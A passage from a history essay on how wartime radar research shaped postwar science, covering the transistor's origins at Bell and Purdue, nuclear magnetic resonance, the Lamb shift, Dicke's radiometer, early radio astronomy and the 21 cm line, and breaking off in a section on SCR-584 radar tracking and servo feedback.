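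Karl Lark-Horovitz, head of physics at Purdue University in Indiana, joined in March 1942 with a contract worth $11,600 for the first year. According to *A History of Physics at Purdue*, by Gartenhaus, Tubis and colleagues, he had worked with crystal detectors in Austria, but nobody else in the group had experience with semiconductors. He had proposed to study lead sulfide, but it performed badly at short wavelengths. Other laboratories were already studying silicon, so his group chose germanium.

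One part of the group purified germanium and grew ingots, another measured the material's electrical properties, and a third made and tested detectors. In September 1942 a graduate student, Seymour Benzer, noticed that some samples could withstand a high voltage in the direction that normally blocks current. By the summer of 1943 the group had diodes that withstood 150 volts. These high-back-voltage diodes were useful in parts of a radar set other than the mixer, where silicon remained the standard material. Bell Laboratories took over their mass production that October.

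OSRD mostly avoided paying for basic research, but the Purdue contract produced a good deal of it. Lark-Horovitz insisted on basic studies alongside the practical work. His group worked out how temperature and impurities affected the number of charge carriers in germanium and how easily they moved. Most of this was not urgent for radar, but anyone hoping to build a new device from germanium would need it.

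### The secret Bell kept from its partners

Bell Laboratories had the largest semiconductor programme in the network and was the most guarded member. At meetings, its representatives mostly kept to its work for the Rad Lab. Seitz considered this understandable for a company with long-term interests in communications.

Bell's most important secret dated from before the Rad Lab existed. On 23 February 1940 Russell Ohl, a Bell radio researcher, was testing a silicon rod that had behaved oddly when he found that light falling on it drove a current through it. The voltage reached almost half a volt, more than ten times what his colleagues had seen from any other light-sensitive cell. The rod had been cut from an ingot whose impurities had separated as it cooled. A technician had happened to cut across the boundary between them, so one end of the rod was p-type and the other was n-type. Ohl and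 the metallurgist Jack Scaff called the boundary a pn junction.

Bell sent silicon, finished detectors and technical information to its American and British partners during the war. But Mervin Kelly, its research director, forbade any mention of the junction outside the company, so Ohl had to cut the junctions out of the ingots and send the British only the p-type material. Bell applied for patents in 1941, and the information stayed classified until the patents were issued on 25 June 1946. The junction stayed secret for more than six years, and for most of that time commercial secrecy kept it even from people cleared for the rest of the detector programme.

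### From detectors to the transistor

In the spring of 1945 Kelly brought the physicist William Shockley back from military consulting to lead solid-state research at Bell. Ohl briefed him on the silicon work on 24 March. Three weeks later Shockley was writing down ideas for an amplifier with no vacuum tube. He proposed to use an electric field to change the number of charge carriers in a thin piece of semiconductor, so that a small signal could control a larger current. Technicians tried it and saw no effect, although in some tests the predicted effect was more than a thousand times larger than the smallest they could have detected.

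John Bardeen, a theoretical physicist who joined the group that October, had an explanation by March 1946. He later attributed a factor of 50 to 100 to the poor quality of the films, in which electrons moved slowly. For the rest, he proposed that electrons became trapped in "surface states" and shielded the interior from the field. An experiment at Purdue supported him. Benzer had pressed two pieces of n-type germanium together and found that the contact behaved like two rectifiers back to back, although it contained no metal. The barrier therefore had to come from the germanium surface itself. Ralph Bray, who had been a graduate student in the Purdue group, writes in *A Case Study in Serendipity* (1997) that this result gave Bardeen confidence in his theory.

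The final experiments took a month. *Minority Carriers and the First Two Transistors* (Riordan and Hoddeson, 1997) reconstructs them from the laboratory notebooks. On 17 November 1947 Walter Brattain, the group's specialist in surfaces, found that a conducting liquid could overcome the shielding. Four days later he and Bardeen used a drop of liquid on silicon to amplify a signal, but only at low frequencies. On 8 December they switched to high-back-voltage germanium and increased the signal's power 330-fold, still only at low frequencies.

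Brattain then replaced the liquid with a spot of gold. He expected a thin layer of oxide to insulate the gold from the germanium, but the two touched directly. On 15 December he and Bardeen found that a positive voltage on the gold increased the current at a metal point nearby, the opposite of what they expected. Bardeen concluded that the gold was feeding holes into the germanium and that the point was collecting them. To get useful amplification, the two contacts had to be about 0.005 cm apart. Brattain wrapped gold foil around the edge of a plastic wedge, slit the foil with a blade and pressed the wedge onto the germanium. The device worked on 16 December, and a week later the group showed it to Bell's executives.

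Some essential parts of the transistor work came from the war programme: relatively pure germanium, methods of doping it and treating its surface, and good measurements of its properties. The researchers also had help from Scaff, Ohl and Henry Theuerer, who had done Bell's wartime materials work. The work on surface states, the use of a liquid and the discovery that one contact could supply holes to another came after the war. Bardeen said that nobody in the original group had worked on semiconductors during the war, although Brattain and a colleague had done so before it. He thought this let them take a fresh look at the problem while using other people's advances.

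The source of the germanium is not entirely clear. In an interview that Bray quotes, Bardeen said that Bell had Purdue's germanium available. But in *The Transistor, A Semi-Conductor Triode* (1948), the letter that announced the device to physicists, Bardeen and Brattain thanked Scaff and Theuerer for supplying the germanium. Bell had been responsible for producing Purdue's diodes since 1943, so its metallurgists may have made the germanium using Purdue's methods.

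### How close Purdue came

Purdue's researchers had been observing part of the transistor effect since the war without recognizing it. Bray's first task was to measure the resistance that current meets as it spreads out from a metal point into germanium. For a contact of diameter d on material of resistivity ρ, theory gives

R = ρ/2d

With a typical resistivity of 10 ohm-cm and a contact diameter of 0.0025 cm, the resistance R should be 2,000 ohms. The actual resistance was a few hundred ohms at most, and Bray often found values 10 to 100 times lower than predicted. The metal point was injecting holes, which added to the charge carriers around it and lowered the resistance. A transistor also injects holes, and it has a second contact to collect them.

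The group described this and other puzzles in its final report, which circulated widely, and discussed them with visitors from Bell and other companies. According to Bray, nobody offered an explanation. In January 1948, at a physics meeting in New York, Benzer told Brattain that putting a second point contact close to the first might solve the puzzle. Brattain had already built a transistor, which Bell was keeping secret while it prepared patents. He agreed that it would be a good experiment and walked away. Bardeen told Seitz that during the same period Lark-Horovitz had asked him and Brattain whether they had any ideas for making an amplifier from these materials.

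Bardeen and Brattain were afraid that Purdue would publish first. Bray thought the main difference was that Bell was looking for an amplifier and Purdue was not. He also described how the Purdue group fell apart after the war, as professors returned to their old subjects and students finished their degrees. In the year before the transistor was invented, hardly anyone was left to talk to. The end of the war made it possible to publish Purdue's results, but it also broke up the team that knew them best. At Bell, Bardeen and Brattain shared an office and had a permanent employer that wanted an amplifier.

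### Would it have happened without the war?

Bell had much of what it needed to invent the transistor before America entered the war. Ohl had tested more than a hundred materials and found silicon the most sensitive. By August 1939 Scaff and Theuerer were helping him melt it in a special furnace, and the pn junction followed six months later. Physicists in several countries had worked out the basic theory of semiconductors and rectifying contacts in the 1930s. In December 1939 Shockley wrote in his notebook that a semiconductor amplifier was "in principle possible", as quoted on the website *RCA History*. The war then took him away from the subject for several years. The war may have delayed work on an amplifier while improving the materials for it.

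The improvement in materials was large, and Bell would have found it hard to match alone. Du Pont produced the purest silicon, and Purdue did the germanium work that mattered most to the transistor. The transistor may not have required germanium, since Bardeen and Brattain reported that the effect also occurred in silicon. But their first silicon device gave no voltage gain, while their first germanium device gave considerable gain, so the work would probably have taken longer without germanium.

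Peacetime research at Bell was not fully open either. In the interview *Jack Scaff* (1975), Scaff told the historian Lillian Hoddeson that before the war Bell published its science but often held back applied technology, including some of his own work on purifying magnetic materials. The wartime programme required Bell to share methods with competitors. In a 1943 memo that Riordan and Hoddeson quote, Kelly wrote that "all of this art" was now available to much of the radio industry, and he expected a struggle for markets after the war. Companies and universities inside the network may have had more access to semiconductor technology under military secrecy than they would have had in peacetime.

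*How Europe Missed The Transistor* (Riordan, 2005) describes how Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, two physicists from the German radar programme, separately invented a device very similar to the transistor, the "transistron", at a Westinghouse subsidiary in Paris. Mataré had worked on detectors with two metal points for the electronics company Telefunken. He had noticed that changing the voltage on one point affected the current through the other, according to *75 Jahre Transistor* in the German electronics magazine ELV. He and Welker had a reliable amplifier in June 1948, about a week before Bell announced its own on 30 June, according to the history website Bunk.

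The transistron makes it unlikely that the transistor depended on Bell or the American detector programme. It is weaker evidence about what would have happened in peacetime, because Mataré's work also began in wartime radar. The two groups built similar amplifiers within about six months of each other, which Riordan attributes partly to wartime advances in purifying silicon and germanium. We can't tell from their work how long those advances would have taken without a war.

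### What carried the knowledge

When Shockley began work on his amplifier in April 1945, nearly all the American wartime research on semiconductors was still secret. It became public gradually over the next three years:

| Date | What became public |
|---|---|
| Late 1945 | The government declassified Purdue's semiconductor research |
| June 1946 | Ohl's patents on silicon detectors and the pn junction |
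| 1947 | Bell's account of its wartime silicon detectors, and Purdue's papers in the *Physical Review* |
| First half of 1948 | *Crystal Rectifiers* |

A determined outsider could therefore have read a good deal about silicon and germanium by December 1947. Bell's technical journal had published Scaff and Ohl's *Development of Silicon Crystal Rectifiers for Microwave Radar Receivers* that January. The outsider would still have been well behind Bell, which had a head start of several years and staff metallurgists who could supply the germanium. Torrey and Whitmer noted in their preface that, at the time of writing, most of the literature was still in reports kept out of the scientific journals for security reasons.

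Reading alone would not have taught someone to make the material well. Torrey and Whitmer called the manufacture of good crystals "still something of an art", which took long experience to learn. They admitted that nobody yet understood why some impurities worked better than others, and that much of the polishing, etching and heating had developed by trial and error. Scaff and Theuerer could pass on this kind of tacit knowledge to Bardeen and Brattain by handing them a finished piece of germanium. Knowledge at Bell therefore moved mainly through people and materials, while reports and conversations supplied Purdue's results.

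The book became useful to other researchers once the transistor was public. In their letter of 25 June 1948, Bardeen and Brattain described the germanium briefly and referred readers to chapter 12 of *Crystal Rectifiers* for how to prepare it. A physicist without wartime clearance could now look up the methods that Purdue and Bell had developed in secret. Germanium diodes were also familiar by then. That summer, the magazine report *Crystal Triode* explained the transistor as a version of the "well known" germanium diode with an extra contact. By October, an engineer at the Tung-Sol Lamp Works had published his own experiments with two contacts on germanium. *A Crystal That Amplifies* (Atkins, 1948) presented them as one of many such attempts since Bell's announcement.

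A different device made the semiconductor industry grow, a transistor that Shockley designed in January 1948. It had layers of n-type and p-type material in place of the two metal points, and it used the kind of junction that Bell had withheld from its wartime partners. It took two to three more years to build because it required purer and more uniform crystals than the war programme had produced. Du Pont's silicon was no longer good enough, and the company chose not to improve it. Bell's own researchers developed the new methods after the war, including growing single crystals.

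## Microwave equipment in postwar physics and radio astronomy

Physicists who left the war laboratories took radar methods, and often radar equipment, into research unrelated to radar. Some of the findings they published in the next few years dated from the war. Radar researchers in Britain and America had detected radio waves from the sun in 1942 but could not disclose it, and the published papers let us measure how long the release was delayed. Physicists also used wartime tools to discover nuclear magnetic resonance and the Lamb shift, but they made both discoveries after the fighting ended and reported them within weeks.

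### Nuclear magnetic resonance

The nucleus of a hydrogen atom is a single proton, which behaves like a tiny spinning magnet. In a magnetic field the proton's axis circles around the direction of the field, much as a leaning top circles around the vertical. Radio waves at exactly the frequency of this circling can flip the proton over, and the sample then absorbs a little of their energy. The frequency is

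f = μB/(Ih)

where B is the strength of the field, μ is the strength of the nuclear magnet, I is its spin (½ for a proton) and h is Planck's constant. For protons this comes to 42.58 MHz per tesla, the unit of magnetic field. The first experiment used a field of about 0.7 tesla, which gives

f = 42.58 × 0.7 ≈ 29.8 MHz

A 30 MHz signal is an ordinary short wave, 10 m long. But radar receivers commonly converted their echoes to about this frequency, so radar engineers had very good amplifiers for it.

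Isidor Rabi, who later proposed the Series, had flipped nuclei in this way in the 1930s, using thin beams in a vacuum, according to the American Physical Society (APS). Over lunch in 1945, Edward Purcell asked two Rad Lab colleagues, Robert Pound and Henry Torrey, why nobody could do the same in a solid, according to *Nuclear Magnetic Resonance* (Horowitz, 2019), which draws on interviews with the physicists. MIT was still paying all three to write for the Series (Torrey co-wrote *Crystal Rectifiers*), and they did the experiment in their spare time.

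Purcell's team built much of its apparatus from leftover radar gear but had to find a magnet elsewhere. In the American Institute of Physics recording *Edward Purcell on putting together an apparatus*, Purcell recalls that he tried to borrow one at MIT and failed. A Harvard colleague then offered an old magnet from cosmic-ray research that stood in a shed. The team filled a metal cavity with almost a litre of paraffin wax from a grocery store. Wax contains many protons, and the team knew from its microwave work that wax absorbs very little radio energy other than through those protons.

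Their main worry was how long the sample had to sit in the magnetic field before they could detect absorption. Heat keeps the protons almost evenly divided between pointing along the field and pointing against it. At 0.7 tesla and room temperature, the surplus pointing along the field is only two or three in a million, and only that surplus produces a net absorption. It builds up gradually after the magnet is turned on, a process called relaxation, and nobody knew how long this took in a solid. Torrey adapted a 1932 theory by the Swedish physicist Ivar Waller and concluded that several hours would be enough, according to Purcell's Nobel lecture, *Research in nuclear magnetism* (1952).

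On Saturday 15 December 1945 Purcell kept the magnet running for most of the day to give the protons in the paraffin time to settle. The team expected the resonance at a magnet current of 73 amperes, searched on both sides of it and found nothing. Late in the day Pound suggested turning the magnet up to full current, and the signal appeared as the current came back down through 80 amperes. The magnet was close to saturation, so the last 2 percent of the field took much more current than they had calculated. The wait was unnecessary, because protons in paraffin settle in about a ten-thousandth of a second.

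Felix Bloch, William Hansen and Martin Packard at Stanford detected nuclear resonance by a different method within about a month. Physics Today (1993) gives the dates on the two letters to the *Physical Review* as 24 December 1945 and 29 January 1946, and describes the experiments as completely independent. The coincidence is only weak evidence that the discovery would have come without the war, because Bloch had also spent part of the war working on radar, in the countermeasures laboratory at Harvard.

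Physicists would probably have detected nuclear resonance within a few years even without radar. Cornelis Gorter of the Netherlands looked for it in solids at Leiden in 1936 and again in 1942, and failed both times. Physicists have since suspected that his crystals were so pure that their nuclei may have taken far too long to reach equilibrium. With a luckier choice of material, he might have succeeded before anyone had microwave radar. In the Soviet Union, Evgeny Zavoisky detected the corresponding resonance of electrons at Kazan in 1944, with modest radio equipment and no link to the Rad Lab. Radar gave Purcell and his colleagues sensitive receivers and the habit of looking for very faint signals.

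The method let any laboratory measure a magnetic field by measuring a radio frequency. By 1952, T. F. Wimett at MIT could compare the magnetism of two kinds of nuclei to about one part in 10 million. The electrons around a nucleus shield it slightly, so protons in different parts of a molecule resonate at slightly different frequencies. Purcell called these shifts a nuisance to physicists measuring nuclei, but chemists used them to work out the structure of molecules. Medical scanning (MRI) followed in the 1970s, which Purcell admitted he had not foreseen.

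### The Lamb shift

The electron in a hydrogen atom can have only certain energies. According to Paul Dirac's 1928 theory, two of these energy levels, labeled 2S½ and 2P½, are exactly equal. Spectroscopists spent years checking the theory against the light that hydrogen gives off. Some confirmed it, while others found discrepancies of up to 8 percent. In 1938 Simon Pasternack suggested that the S level might lie slightly above the P level.

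The Doppler effect made the question hard to settle with light. Atoms moving towards the observer give off light at a slightly higher frequency, and atoms moving away at a slightly lower one. At room temperature this spreads the red line of hydrogen over roughly 6,000 MHz, several times the size of the shift. But the spread is proportional to the frequency, so for a microwave at 10,000 MHz it is only about a tenth of a megahertz.

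Willis Lamb joined the Columbia Radiation Laboratory, the Rad Lab's sister laboratory, in 1943 to work on sources of very short microwaves. After the war he and Robert Retherford stayed there to study hydrogen with money from the Army Signal Corps. In *Fine Structure of the Hydrogen Atom by a Microwave Method*, Lamb and Retherford (1947) noted that the distance between the 2P½ and 2P3⁄2 levels corresponds to a wavelength of 2.74 cm. They credited "the great wartime advances in microwave techniques" near 3 cm with making the experiment possible.

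They could not simply shine microwaves through hydrogen and look for absorption, because too few of its atoms are in the right state. Instead they relied on the S level's unusually long life. An atom in that state lasts about a seventh of a second if nothing disturbs it, while an atom in a P state drops to its lowest energy in less than two billionths of a second. The experiment had four stages:

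1. A hot tungsten oven split hydrogen molecules into atoms, which left through a slit as a beam.
2. A stream of electrons struck the beam and raised about one atom in a hundred million to the S level.
3. The surviving S atoms hit a metal plate and knocked electrons out of it, producing a current of about a hundred-trillionth of an ampere.
4. Microwaves crossed the beam on the way. At the right frequency they moved atoms from the S level to a P level, where the atoms lost their energy before reaching the plate, and the current fell.

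Lamb and Retherford kept the microwave frequency fixed and varied a magnetic field, which moves the energy levels by known amounts, until the current dipped. They repeated this at wavelengths from 2.4 to 18.5 cm. The results fitted Dirac's theory only if the S level was higher than he had predicted by about 1,000 MHz, or 9 percent of the distance between the P levels. UC San Diego's *The Lamb Shift* gives the later value of this difference as 1,057.864 MHz.

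Lamb and Retherford discussed the result at a conference on Shelter Island, New York, in the first three days of June 1947, and the paper appeared on 1 August. For years, theorists' calculations of the electron's interaction with light had given infinite answers. The hydrogen measurements gave them a small, definite number to explain. According to Smith (2002), in *Theory, Experiment, and Shelter Island*, the measurements gave Hans Bethe, Julian Schwinger, Richard Feynman and others the impetus to solve the problem.

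The war's contribution is easier to see here than in nuclear resonance. Pasternack had the right idea in 1938, but optical spectroscopists did not prove it in the next nine years. They lacked a good source of 3 cm waves, which the radar programme developed and mass-produced in the meantime.

### Dicke's radiometer

Every warm object gives off faint radio noise, but a radio receiver's own noise is usually much stronger. In 1944 Robert Dicke, a physicist in Purcell's group at the Rad Lab, developed an instrument that could measure the object's noise despite the receiver's. He called it a microwave radiometer.

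Radio noise from an object is proportional to its temperature, so engineers describe noise in degrees. Suppose a receiver's noise is equivalent to 3,000 degrees and someone wants to detect a change of one degree in whatever the antenna is pointing at. Averaging makes this possible. A receiver that accepts a band of frequencies B wide produces about B independent samples of noise each second, so over a time τ the average is uncertain by about

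ΔT ≈ T/√(Bτ)

where T is the total noise. Dicke (1946), in *The Measurement of Thermal Radiation at Microwave Frequencies*, worked through an example with a bandwidth of 10 MHz and an averaging time of one second:

ΔT ≈ 3,000/√(10,000,000 × 1) ≈ 1 degree

He compared the calculation to tossing coins. The more tosses, the closer the share of heads comes to a half.

The receiver's amplification also drifts. If it rises by 0.1 percent, the meter reads 3 degrees too high, and averaging cannot distinguish this error from a warmer sky. Dicke solved this by repeatedly comparing the antenna with an object at a known temperature. A motor turned an absorbing wheel so that it entered the pipe between the antenna and the receiver 30 times a second. The receiver alternated between measuring the antenna and the wheel, and another circuit picked out only the part of the output that changed in step with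 the wheel. The amplification hardly drifts in a thirtieth of a second, so both measurements have nearly the same error, which cancels when the circuit takes the difference.

The drawback is that the receiver spends half its time measuring the wheel. With a longer averaging time, a real instrument still reached 0.4 degrees, close to the 0.46 that Dicke calculated. The corresponding power was about 10⁻¹⁶ watt. Dicke recalled in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1980) that his division head came to check the claim and held a lit cigar in front of the antenna, and the meter went off the scale.

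Dicke got the idea from radar work. He had already built an amplifier, later known as a lock-in amplifier, that used the same switching principle to measure the patterns of radar antennas. His paper on the radiometer came out in July 1946, about two years after he invented it.

### Water vapour, ammonia and the maser

Dicke first used the radiometer to find out why the Rad Lab's 1.25 cm radar sets performed poorly. In the autumn of 1944 he took his first crude model onto an MIT roof and showed that water vapour absorbed waves of that length much more strongly than anyone had expected.

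He could measure this without sending a signal through the air, because a gas that absorbs radio waves also emits them. If air at 290 degrees above absolute zero absorbs 10 percent of the radiation passing through it, the sky appears to have a temperature of 29 degrees. An instrument that can detect 0.4 degrees can, in principle, reveal an absorption of about 0.14 percent. Dicke and his colleagues repeated the measurements at three wavelengths in Florida in April 1945. The US National Radio Astronomy Observatory's *Interview with Edward Mills Purcell* (1977) confirms that the group used the radiometer heavily for this work.

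More than a year earlier, in the summer of 1943, George Southworth's team at Bell Laboratories had found that even clear air absorbed waves of 1.25 cm. Bell circulated technical reports to authorized readers, but work on the sets continued.

Water vapour absorbs microwaves near this wavelength because its molecules can take up energy only in certain amounts, one of which matches a frequency of about 22,000 MHz. Other molecules absorb at their own frequencies, so a chemist can identify a gas, and work out the shape of its molecules, from the microwaves it absorbs. In 1934 Claud Cleeton and Neal Williams at the University of Michigan had seen ammonia absorb waves near 1.25 cm, using tubes they made themselves. The war left laboratories with reliable generators and detectors for this region, which were now of little use for long-range radar. In 1946 researchers at Oxford, Westinghouse and Bell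 separately found that ammonia's absorption consists of many sharp lines.

The researcher at Bell was Charles Townes, who had designed radar bombing systems during the war. He moved to Columbia in 1948 and tried to produce waves shorter than any tube could generate. In 1951 he thought of using molecules as the source. An ammonia molecule in the higher of two energy states drops to the lower one when a wave of the right frequency passes, and adds energy to the wave. Normally more molecules are in the lower state, where they absorb energy from the wave instead. Townes, James Gordon and Herbert Zeiger used electric fields to remove the lower-state molecules from a beam of ammonia and sent the rest into a metal cavity tuned to about 24,000 MHz. By 1954 the wave in the cavity was sustaining itself. They called the device a maser, for microwave amplification by stimulated emission of radiation.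 The laser applies the same principle to light.

Horowitz thinks there is a good case that wartime radar led to the maser. Radar work certainly trained Townes and supplied the equipment. But Townes had the decisive idea six years after the war, and Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov developed the same principle independently in Moscow. The three shared the Nobel Prize in 1964.

### Radio waves from the sun

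Karl Jansky, a Bell engineer looking for sources of static, had discovered radio waves from the Milky Way in the early 1930s. Astronomers took little notice. Grote Reber, a radio engineer in Wheaton, Illinois, built a 9 m dish in his back yard and continued the work alone while holding a full-time job.

In February 1942 German jamming helped two battleships escape through the English Channel, and the British Army asked the physicist Stanley Hey to investigate jamming of its radars. At the end of the month, operators of sets at wavelengths of 4 to 6 m reported severe interference. Hey found that it came from the direction of the sun, which had a large group of sunspots at the time. *Solar Radiations in the 4–6 Metre Radio Wave-Length Band* (Hey, 1946) put its strength at about 100,000 times what a body at the sun's surface temperature of 6,000 degrees should produce. Heat alone would produce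 such strong radiation only at some 600 million degrees. According to IEEE AESS's *Basil Schonland and Stanley Hey*, wartime restrictions kept Hey from publishing, and some of his colleagues did not believe him.

Four months later, without knowing of Hey's work, Southworth's group at Bell pointed a 3.2 cm receiver at the sun. *Early History of Radio Astronomy* (Southworth, 1956) dates the first detection to 29 June 1942. Unlike Hey, the group had detected the steady radiation that physicists had long expected from a hot body. Southworth's reports went to authorized readers in America and Britain, and a few copies reached the Harvard College Observatory. He tried repeatedly for a year or more to get permission to publish, perhaps because officials feared that the paper would reveal which frequencies Allied radar used. He finally removed the frequencies and the details of his apparatus, and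 the paper came out in April 1945. Astronomers could learn from it that the sun emitted microwaves, but without the frequencies they could not properly compare the result with theory or with other measurements.

Reber, a private citizen with a home-made dish, was not bound by secrecy rules. He published his first astronomical paper in June 1940, and in 1944 the *Astrophysical Journal* printed his map of radio waves from the sky and his own detection of the sun. Covington dates the observations to the winter of 1943–44. Reber thus announced the sun's radio emission before either of the well-equipped secret groups that had detected it earlier.

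Orchiston, Slee and Burman (2006) count independent detections of radio emission from the sun in the United States, Britain, Denmark, Australia and New Zealand. In March and April 1945 Elizabeth Alexander, a geologist by training, coordinated observations from five New Zealand radar stations. Her secret report reached the Radiophysics Laboratory in Sydney in mid-1945, at almost the same time as a secret British Army report and Reber's published paper. Joseph Pawsey's group at the laboratory took over an air force radar at Collaroy, on the coast, and began observing the sun on 3 October 1945.

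The Australians made good use of the site. The radar's beam was about 10 degrees wide, far too broad to show where on the sun the waves came from. But at sunrise the antenna received the waves twice, once directly and once by reflection from the sea. The two sets of waves alternately reinforced and cancelled each other as the sun climbed. For an antenna at height h, the angle between one peak and the next is about λ/2h, so at a wavelength of 1.5 m and a height of 107 m it is

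1.5/(2 × 107) ≈ 0.007 radian, or 0.4 degrees

The sun is about half a degree across. In February 1946, the team used such patterns to show that its strongest emission came from a narrow strip containing a giant sunspot group.

The dates of these discoveries give a range of release lags:

| Result | Obtained | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hey: sun at 4–6 m | February 1942 | January 1946 | Nearly 4 years |
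| Southworth: sun at 3.2 cm | June 1942 | April 1945, with details removed | Nearly 3 years |
| Reber: sun at 1.9 m | Winter of 1943–44 | 1944 | Under a year |
| Dicke: radiometer | 1944 | July 1946 | About 2 years |
| Pawsey's group: sun at 1.5 m | October 1945 | February 1946 | 4 months |

Sir Edward Appleton, a leading radio physicist, told the British public about solar radio noise before Hey did. He discussed it in *Nature* on 3 November 1945, as Wireless World's *Signals from the Sun* (1946) reported.

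Secrecy probably set astronomy back by less than the full delays in the table, such as Hey's four years. Most of the people who could have followed up his discovery in 1942 were building radars, and Reber's open papers set off no rush of observations during the war. Competing duties also slowed research. Southworth had to fit his observations around other work, and Bell then assigned him to a task that he thought possibly more important but certainly less interesting. By the time he was free again, other groups were established and he decided not to return to the subject.

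### The 21 cm line

The most productive wartime response to Reber's work came from Jan Oort, an astronomer at Leiden, in the German-occupied Netherlands, who studied the structure of the Milky Way. Oort saw the work in a smuggled journal, according to *Radioastronomy's First Spectral Line* (Horowitz, 2020). Dust blocks starlight from most of the galaxy, but radio waves pass through it. If a common gas emitted radio waves at one sharp frequency, Oort could use the Doppler effect to measure how fast the gas was moving and map the galaxy's rotation.

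He asked a student, Hendrik van de Hulst, to look for such a line, and in 1944 van de Hulst found a candidate in hydrogen. The atom's proton and electron behave like small magnets that can point the same way or opposite ways. When they switch from pointing the same way to pointing opposite ways, the atom emits a wave at 1,420 MHz, or 21 cm. A single atom does this on average only once in about 11 million years, but the galaxy contains a vast amount of hydrogen. Van de Hulst published the prediction in a Dutch journal in 1945, but he was not confident that anyone would detect the line.

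For several years nobody detected the hydrogen line. Reber started designing a receiver in 1947 but set it aside when he changed jobs, according to NRAO. In the Soviet Union, Iosif Shklovsky calculated that the line was detectable and urged his colleagues to look for it. One of them dropped the project after the theorist Lev Landau called it "pathological".

Purcell's student Harold Ewen took it up at Harvard in 1950, working at weekends. *A perfect proposal* (Kleppner and Horowitz, 2016) describes the application for a $500 grant from a private fund. Nearly every part of the receiver had some link to the radar programme. Its oscillator came from a surplus radar jammer. The mixer used Pound's design and radar-type crystals donated by Bell Laboratories. Samuel Silver, editor of the Series volume on antennas, advised on the horn, which Ewen built from plywood and copper sheet.

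Purcell suggested a version of Dicke's switching. Instead of comparing the antenna with a warm absorber, the receiver jumped 30 times a second between the expected frequency and one slightly to the side. Noise that was the same at both frequencies cancelled, and a sharp line would remain. Ewen first used a jump of 10 kilohertz (kHz) and later 25 kHz, and found nothing. The Doppler effect explains why. Gas moving at a speed v shifts the line by

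Δf = fv/c

which is 4.7 kHz for each kilometre per second. A jump of 25 kHz therefore covers a difference in speed of only about 5 km per second. Clouds of gas in the galaxy differ by more than that, so the receiver was probably comparing one part of the line with another. A jump of 75 kHz, equivalent to 16 km per second, needed a new $300 receiver, and Purcell gave Ewen the cash from his own wallet. The line appeared on 25 March 1951.

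In April Ewen learned that van de Hulst was teaching at Harvard that term and Oort's group had been searching for the line for years. Ewen explained the switching method to Oort by telephone. The Dutch, using converted radar equipment, detected the line on 11 May. An Australian visitor at Harvard wrote home about it, and Pawsey's colleagues built a receiver and found the line on 12 July, according to NRAO's *The Ewen-Purcell Horn at Green Bank*. Purcell asked *Nature* to delay his paper so that the other groups could confirm the result, and all three reports came out together on 1 September 1951.

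Secret groups repeatedly detected solar radio waves because they did not know of one another's work. In 1951, by contrast, an open exchange let two more laboratories repeat a difficult measurement in less than four months. Yet ignorance of other groups' work also helped. Ewen later said that he and Purcell would not have tried if they had known the Dutch were already searching.

### People, surplus and money

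The books came out too late to help with most of this work. Purcell and his colleagues found nuclear resonance before any volume of the Series had appeared, and Lamb and Retherford finished their first measurements when few volumes were out. Ewen could have read the volumes on mixers and antennas, but he could also talk to the people who had produced them. Outsiders needed the books more, though none of the first discoveries described here clearly depended on them.

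Trained people mattered most. Martin Ryle, who had worked on radar countermeasures, returned to Cambridge after the war without a research subject. According to an interview recorded by Web of Stories, the physicist Jack Ratcliffe suggested that he study radio waves from the sun. Ryle later built one of the world's leading radio astronomy groups. Hey could not publish his discovery until 1946, but by then it had spread among British radar scientists, who knew how to follow it up.

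Surplus equipment let these people start cheaply. Hey provided Bernard Lovell with an Army radar for what became the Jodrell Bank observatory near Manchester, and Cornell University got two old American radars for its first radio astronomy project. A jammer or a searchlight-sized antenna would have been far beyond a student's budget at its original price. Ewen still needed the skill to turn a jammer into a steady oscillator, which he did by standing it on cotton wool and giving it a carefully regulated power supply.

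Military grants then kept much of the research going. The Signal Corps paid for the Lamb shift measurements, and the Office of Naval Research supported Cornell. MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics, the Rad Lab's most direct successor on campus, grew out of a basic research division that OSRD kept running for the first half of 1946, and it inherited staff and equipment. From that summer the armed services jointly funded it and similar laboratories at Columbia and Harvard, and left the researchers considerable freedom to choose their problems and publish the results. The officers wanted a supply of new electronics and people trained in it. The money gave physicists who had learned to use microwaves during the war a reason to keep working with them.

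Britain and Australia moved ahead of the United States in radio astronomy in the late 1940s, even though America had Jansky, Reber, Dicke and the largest radar laboratory. The Rad Lab had closed, Dicke had gone to Princeton and Southworth had moved to other work. The Sydney laboratory kept its radar staff together and needed a peacetime subject for them. Orchiston and colleagues write that the success of the first solar observations helped justify radio astronomy as part of the laboratory's new programme.

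## Automatic control and signal detection theory

The wartime theory behind radar became public at very different speeds, even though theory needs no surplus equipment or skilled metallurgists to spread once restrictions end. By 1947 anyone could buy a textbook on the control methods in the Rad Lab's best tracking radar. Norbert Wiener's 1942 report on prediction came out in 1949, and most engineers could not easily get a 1943 report on detecting faint echoes until 1963.

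### A radar that followed its target

The SCR-584 was a 10 cm radar used to aim anti-aircraft guns by tracking an aircraft's position. With earlier sets, an operator watched a screen and turned a handwheel to keep a marker on the right echo. Mindell (1996), in *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, describes how the Rad Lab set out to automate that job in one of its first three projects. Louis Ridenour, who later edited the Series, led the work.

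The antenna's beam pointed slightly to one side of the dish's axis and swept around that axis 30 times a second. A target on the axis gave a steady echo, but the echo from a target off the axis grew stronger and weaker once per turn. The moment when the echo peaked showed which side of the axis the target was on, as the Science Museum Group's *Aerial assembly and pedestal from SCR 584 tracking radar, c.1944* explains. Motors then turned the antenna toward the target.

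The group first tested the method on an MIT roof at the end of May 1941. The Army adopted the radar in April 1942 and ordered more than a thousand. An Army project sheet of August 1943, marked secret and reproduced in InfoAge's *Radio Set SCR-584*, lists the radar's range as 32,000 yards (about 29 km). According to Mindell, the radar could follow an aircraft at that distance to within a twentieth of a degree.

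The radar passed its measurements to the M-9, an electrical computer from Bell Laboratories that aimed the guns. Both reached England in time for the German V-1 flying bombs, which flew straight and level and so suited the M-9's assumptions. Between 17 July and 31 August 1944 the guns shot down 1,286 V-1s, about a third of those that came over. Part of this success was due to a new fuse that set off the shells near the target.

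### Feedback and stability

The tracking system is a feedback loop: it measures the error in its own position and uses that measurement to reduce the error. Engineers call a motor controlled in this way a servomechanism, or servo. In the simplest design, the motor turns at a speed proportional to the error:

turning speed = K × error

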